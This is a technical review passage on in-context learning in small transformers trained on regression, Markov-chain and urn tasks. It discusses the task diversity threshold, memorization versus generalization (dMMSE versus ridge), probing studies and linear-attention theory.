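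### Selection outside the pretraining mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested how far selection extends. They trained a model the same size as Garg and colleagues' on an even mixture of dense linear functions, which have 20 non-zero weights, and sparse ones, which have two. With 16 examples, it was about as accurate on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone. Smaller models selected less well, especially on sparse functions.

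They then varied the number of non-zero weights. For very sparse or very dense functions, the model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the corresponding specialist. At around four non-zero weights, they fell between the two specialists' predictions, as one would expect if the model were averaging the two rather than choosing one.

This blending didn't extend to new kinds of function. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another model on straight lines and cosine curves with one input. It predicted well when the examples came from either family, but erratically when they came from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine in which both contributed substantially. It also failed on cosines with frequencies far outside the usual range, only about 100 of which would have appeared among a billion pretraining prompts.

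Yadlowsky and colleagues treat the model's failure to fit the sum of a line and a cosine as a limit on model selection. It is one, but it is also consistent with the Bayesian reading. A Bayesian average over lines and cosines gives no probability to their sum, so nothing in pretraining rewards the model for fitting one. The failure does rule out reading Bai and colleagues' title, *Transformers as Statisticians*, to mean that the model works as a human statistician would, since a human who saw a wave around a sloping line would add the two terms.

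### What trained models compute inside

Akyürek and colleagues looked for signs of known algorithms in trained models and found that the closest match depended on the model's depth. On noise-free problems in eight dimensions, one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and models with eight or more matched least squares. Gradient descent would produce a similar progression, because stopping it early leaves the weights too small in directions where the examples give little information, much as a ridge penalty does. Other methods that improve with each layer could produce it too.

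They also trained probes, which are small networks that predict a chosen quantity from a model's internal vectors. In a four-dimensional problem, a probe could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least squares weight vector from around layer 12. Gradient descent and the ridge formula both use Xᵀy to compute the weights, so this order is consistent with either method. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, although a linear probe would be enough to read these quantities in the constructions.

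A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, showed this in transformers trained to find a given digit of a number N written in base B. The obvious method divides N by a power of B, and a linear probe could read that quotient almost perfectly at the position that specifies which digit to find. Darade and Thorat then replaced the signals that the output positions read from that position with the corresponding signals from another prompt. If the other prompt asked for a different digit, the answer changed to match it 99.8% of the time. If only N or B differed, the answer never changed. The answer therefore depended on the signal for which digit to find, not on the quotient. Akyürek and colleagues did not run this kind of intervention, so their probes do not show whether the model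 uses the weight vector it appears to contain.

Transformers' behaviour on altered problems gives a reason to doubt that they use standard gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸ when the labels became ten times larger. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would give a factor of 100, because its predictions scale with the labels.

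The proofs of Bai and colleagues also use ReLU attention, while most transformers use softmax attention, in which the weights on all tokens add up to 1. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) analysed a one-layer softmax model on a classification task in which each point belongs to the nearest of several hidden class vectors. They showed that the model can perform one step of gradient descent in a transformed space, with a step size that depends on the prompt, and that trained models behave much like this. However, a single step starting from zero is a simple algorithm. It is a vote in which the examples most similar to the query count most, and could equally be called a form of nearest-neighbour averaging.

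The most detailed comparison of a construction with trained weights is for a much smaller problem, regression with a single input variable. Least squares requires a division here, which attention alone doesn't provide. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows that layer normalization, the step that rescales a transformer's internal vectors, can perform this division. Small transformers trained to reproduce the least squares answer, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, sometimes rely mainly on this method. But in one training run the model apparently did not divide in this way, and other components improved the fit further. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), acknowledges that the earlier analysis does not fully explain the trained transformer.

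## Experiments and theory on how many training tasks are needed to solve new ones

Bai and colleagues trained their models with a new weight vector in every prompt, so memorizing tasks could not have helped. Raventós and colleagues made memorization possible by reusing a fixed list of M eight-dimensional weight vectors across 128 million training sequences. Training therefore favors the memorizing estimator, dMMSE, but ridge regression is the one that works on new tasks.

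### Where the threshold lies

With up to about 64 tasks, the trained model matches dMMSE. As the number of tasks M grows further, the model's error on new tasks falls towards that of ridge regression, much faster than dMMSE's error does. This gain comes with a higher error than dMMSE on the seen tasks, even though that is the error training minimizes.

These results come from one fixed amount of training. To see where more training leads, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per step. One would expect extra practice on the same tasks to favour memorization at every M, but it did so only up to a point:

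| Tasks (M) | Sequences per task at first | Error on new tasks | Effect of more sequences per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁶ = 64 | 2,000,000 | Like dMMSE | Closer to dMMSE |
| 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 125,000 | Between dMMSE and ridge | Further from ridge |
| 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 3,900 | Like ridge | Closer to ridge |

The task diversity threshold is the number of training tasks above which more training on a finite list of tasks makes the model better, rather than worse, at tasks that are not on the list. The threshold lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ for the main model, which has eight layers, and between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller model with four layers.

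A list of 2¹⁴ training tasks covers the possible tasks poorly. Among that many random vectors in eight dimensions, the closest one to a new task vector of typical length (2.8) is about 1 away. Predicting with that vector would give a normalized error of about 0.13, compared with 0.03 for ridge regression after 16 examples.

Garg and colleagues had good results with only 10,000 weight vectors in 20 dimensions, which is consistent with the higher threshold suggested by Raventós and colleagues' experiments. Garg and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks after a single amount of training, about 3,200 prompts per task. By that criterion, Raventós and colleagues' models also start to do well with far fewer tasks than the threshold. The threshold instead depends on the direction in which further training moves a model. Judging by the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found in 16 and 32 dimensions,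 10,000 tasks would be too few in 20, so much longer training might have made Garg and colleagues' model worse on new tasks.

### Could the models simply be undertrained?

A model above the threshold might eventually memorize its tasks if trained long enough. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training the small model four times longer, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not change.

They also tracked how far the small model's predictions were from those of ridge regression during training. With few tasks, the distance shrank at first, then grew as the model's predictions approached those of dMMSE. The training time before the distance started growing was proportional to about M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks should make it about 1.9 times as long. But with more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the distance was still shrinking when training stopped. This suggests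 that training proceeds differently with that many tasks, although no finite run can rule out that the distance would start growing much later.

To examine what the model had learned, Raventós and colleagues tested it on weight vectors between pairs of seen tasks, rescaled to a normal length. Halfway between two seen tasks, a model trained on 2⁵ tasks did no better than dMMSE. With 2¹⁰ tasks it beat dMMSE but not ridge, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge.

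In the other test, Raventós and colleagues checked whether the model might simply memorize its tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in dMMSE with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more tasks, the transformer did better than this smoothed estimator, so imprecise memory of individual tasks is not enough to explain its accuracy.

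### Dimension, regularization and model size

The threshold roughly doubles each time the dimension of the problem doubles, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at d = 8 to 2¹⁵ at d = 16 and 2¹⁶ at d = 32. Raventós and colleagues used a larger model for this comparison and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. For dMMSE, the number needed to cover the possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stays close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while dMMSE falls further behind as the dimension grows. Results at three dimensions are limited evidence for a linear law, but they show that the transformer doesn't need a dense covering of tasks.

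Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights during training, lowers the threshold but also makes the model less accurate above it.

Making the small model wider or deeper raises its threshold. The main model has about eight times as many weights as the small one, by the usual formula for GPT-2 style layers, and its threshold is also about eight times higher. Both results would fit a limit set by how many tasks a network has the capacity to memorize. However, widening the main model did not raise its threshold further, so capacity can't be the only factor.

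### Why Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian

An earlier theory held that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks, meaning that the model infers which task the examples come from and predicts accordingly. In this experiment, dMMSE performs exactly that inference. The theory describes the model well below the threshold, but above it the model departs from dMMSE and has a higher training error, which is why Raventós and colleagues call its behaviour non-Bayesian.

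The label is relative to the list of pretraining tasks. Ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor when tasks come from a normal distribution, as the M vectors originally did. It is unclear why a model that sees only M tasks learns the predictor for the distribution they came from. The same thing happens when tasks come from a Laplace distribution, where the optimal predictor is no longer ridge regression. The threshold is again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

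### An ability that can disappear

Below the threshold, a model can learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability. Panwar and colleagues had observed this transient generalization earlier, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in a two-layer model in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and later rose to that of dMMSE. With 362 tasks or more, the model settled near ridge and stayed there until training ended.

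362 is far below 2¹⁴, but the two numbers measure different things. Carroll and colleagues recorded where a model ended up after one training run, not which way extra data would move it. They also used a different architecture and half the noise variance.

Their explanation applies Bayesian statistics to the network's weights. Suppose one solution is simple but slightly inaccurate and another is accurate but complex. After n samples, the advantage of the accurate solution grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for its complexity grows only with log n. The simple solution is therefore favored until n is large enough for the accurate one to overtake it. For example, if the complexity gap is 50, the switch comes at about 55,000 samples with a loss gap of 0.01 and at about 670,000 with a loss gap of 0.001.

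In the regression problem, ridge is the simple solution and dMMSE the complex one. More tasks make dMMSE more complex and reduce its advantage in training error, so the switch from ridge to dMMSE should come later. Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of their trained models from how quickly the error rises when the weights change slightly. As expected, the memorizing models became more complex as the number of tasks grew, and overtook the ridge-like models in complexity around the point where transient generalization began. But their complexity stopped growing above 32 tasks, which the theory did not predict.

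The theory also doesn't fully account for the threshold. It implies that models always switch from ridge to dMMSE eventually, but models above the threshold never switched. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training, the network losing its ability to change, or a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

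Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs. They treat the transformer as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor (dMMSE in regression) and a generalizing one (ridge). The weights change during training according to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

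N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the training loss. ΔK is the extra complexity of memorizing. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, including the full table of tasks for dMMSE, and raised the compressed sizes to a power β. So the odds of memorizing rise with the evidence for it and fall with its complexity. The exponent 1 − α reflects that each training step adds less evidence than the one before.

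Only three parameters, α, β and γ, are fitted to the transformer's behaviour. The formula then accounts for the transformer's predictions across many values of N and M, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression. That is a strong result for so few parameters, but it applies only to prompts from seen tasks, at most 2¹² tasks and 100,000 steps.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over. More tasks raise ΔK and lower ΔL, and the exponent magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would quadruple the time. On this account, a model above the task diversity threshold would also switch to memorizing if training continued long enough.

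Wurgaft and colleagues go further and say that models drift towards memorizing even at high task diversity, which they present as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues. Their main evidence comes from a simpler problem, in which the model predicts the type of the next ball drawn from an urn. It can do this by memorizing the urns used in training or by counting the balls drawn so far.

They do report the drift in regression too, with 256 and 512 tasks, but this result depends on how they measure distance. Suppose ridge and dMMSE are 0.30 apart, and a model's distance from ridge falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from dMMSE falls from 0.30 to 0.24. On their relative scale, where 0 means ridge and 1 means dMMSE, the model moves from 0.17 to 0.23. It drifts towards memorizing by this measure, even though it also gets closer to ridge.

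The regression data show this pattern, so they don't contradict the absolute distances from ridge regression that Raventós and colleagues measured. But they cast doubt on the inference that the distance will keep shrinking indefinitely, because with 64 tasks it shrank at first and then grew. Wurgaft and colleagues think the same reversal would probably occur in models trained on more tasks, but their runs were too short to show it.

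Results from the urn problem are some reason to be cautious about that extrapolation. At a constant learning rate, some models appeared to level off before fully switching to memorizing. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau, but the effect was sensitive to small changes in the schedule. In the longest runs, of 2 and 10 million steps, memorizing took over later than the formula predicted.

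### Is the behaviour Bayesian after all?

Wurgaft and colleagues respond to the "non-Bayesian" label by examining the learner's starting assumptions. A learner that assigns higher prior probability to simple predictors can rationally prefer ridge, even if dMMSE has lower training loss. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if the learner prefers simplicity and uses training data inefficiently.

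The two groups mostly disagree about what "Bayesian" should mean. Raventós and colleagues use it for inference over the pretraining tasks, which their experiment rules out above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues mean inference over whole predictors during training. Their account needs both of its assumptions, because without the exponent 1 − α from the second, the formula predicts that models memorize much too soon. An ideal Bayesian learner with the same preference for simplicity would therefore memorize earlier than real transformers do.

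### A finite limit on memorization

Whether a model can keep generalizing forever depends on how the time it takes to memorize grows with the number of training tasks, M. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a finite time for any finite M, as long as memorizing gives a lower training loss than generalizing. They allow that the time could approach infinity when the memorizing and generalizing predictors become nearly identical.

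In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found signs of a limit at a finite number of tasks. Their tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. They trained a two-layer transformer on a fixed set of ten-state chains, which it can either memorize or handle by estimating the transition probabilities from the prompt.

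When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorizes them and never learns the best general method. Gibson and colleagues attribute this first threshold to a race between two circuits. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the general method, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling the model which chain it was seeing.

Above 94 chains, the model learns the general method first and may memorize the chains later. The delay before memorization grows as 1/(7,000 − M)², where M is the number of chains, so it is 25 times longer at 6,300 chains than at 3,500. It becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. That figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve, but the fraction of chains that the models had memorized points to a similar value. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on more chains than this never memorizes them.

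Gibson and colleagues trace the limit on how many Markov chains the model can memorize to the circuit that memorizes them. This circuit averages information from the whole sequence into one internal vector that identifies the chain, and later parts of the network use the vector to retrieve the chain's transition probabilities. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the model's predictions followed the other chain. With too many chains, the circuit can't reliably distinguish and retrieve them, even with more training.

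A limit of this kind would answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open, and it would fit the higher threshold of larger regression models. The break that Raventós and colleagues saw above 2¹⁰ tasks would also be expected if the time to memorize were approaching infinity. But a very long finite delay would look the same, and regression differs from the Markov problem in that the model has to store eight numbers per task instead of 90.

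### Models simple enough to solve

Theorists can prove more about a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and the small network after it. For a query x, its prediction reduces to

$$\hat y=x^\top\Gamma c,\qquad c=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_jx_j$$

where training determines the d × d matrix Γ. If the inputs follow the standard normal distribution, the best choice of Γ for M training tasks is

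$$\Gamma=S\Big[\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)S+\frac{\operatorname{tr}S+\sigma^2}{k}\,I\Big]^{-1},\qquad S=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}w^{(i)}w^{(i)\top}$$

Here tr S is the sum of the diagonal entries of S. The training tasks affect the model only through S, which measures how large the weights are on average in each direction. With fewer than d tasks, some directions are missing from S, and the model ignores the part of a new task that lies in them. Once M is well above d, S is close to its value for unlimited tasks. With 800 tasks in eight dimensions, it is within about 20% of that value in every direction.

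Lu and colleagues analysed linear attention in the limit of very large problems. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Lu's group proved that the learned solution undergoes a second-order phase transition as the number of tasks grows, meaning it changes continuously but its rate of change jumps.

However, this network cannot memorize tasks the way dMMSE does. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = −1. Their S equals 1, the same as for the standard normal distribution, so a linear attention layer trained on these two tasks is identical to one trained on unlimited tasks from that distribution. The layer therefore cannot reproduce the competition between dMMSE and ridge that produces transient generalization in full transformers. Its normalized error is also high. At the settings of Raventós and colleagues, it is at best 0.37 after 16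 examples, about ten times that of ridge.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, use linear attention to study a kind of diversity other than the number of tasks. They compare drawing weight vectors from two overlapping subspaces with drawing them from the whole space that the two span. Training is faster with the two subspaces. The shared directions appear in both halves of the data, so the model learns them first, which helps it learn the rest faster. The main growth phase shortens by at most 17%, which happens when the subspaces share about 17% of their directions.

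After training, the model also solves new tasks in the combined span, including mixtures of the two subspaces that never occurred in training. Outside the span, its error grows with the angle between the new task and the training subspaces. This result can't explain the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, because eight random weight vectors span all eight dimensions, but their transformers needed more than 16,000.

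Kwon and colleagues' analysis of training speed also assumes infinitely many examples per prompt. In that limit c equals w, so the examples identify the task completely. Real prompts are short enough to leave some doubt about the task. For tasks seen in pretraining, the choice between dMMSE and ridge matters most when there is such doubt.
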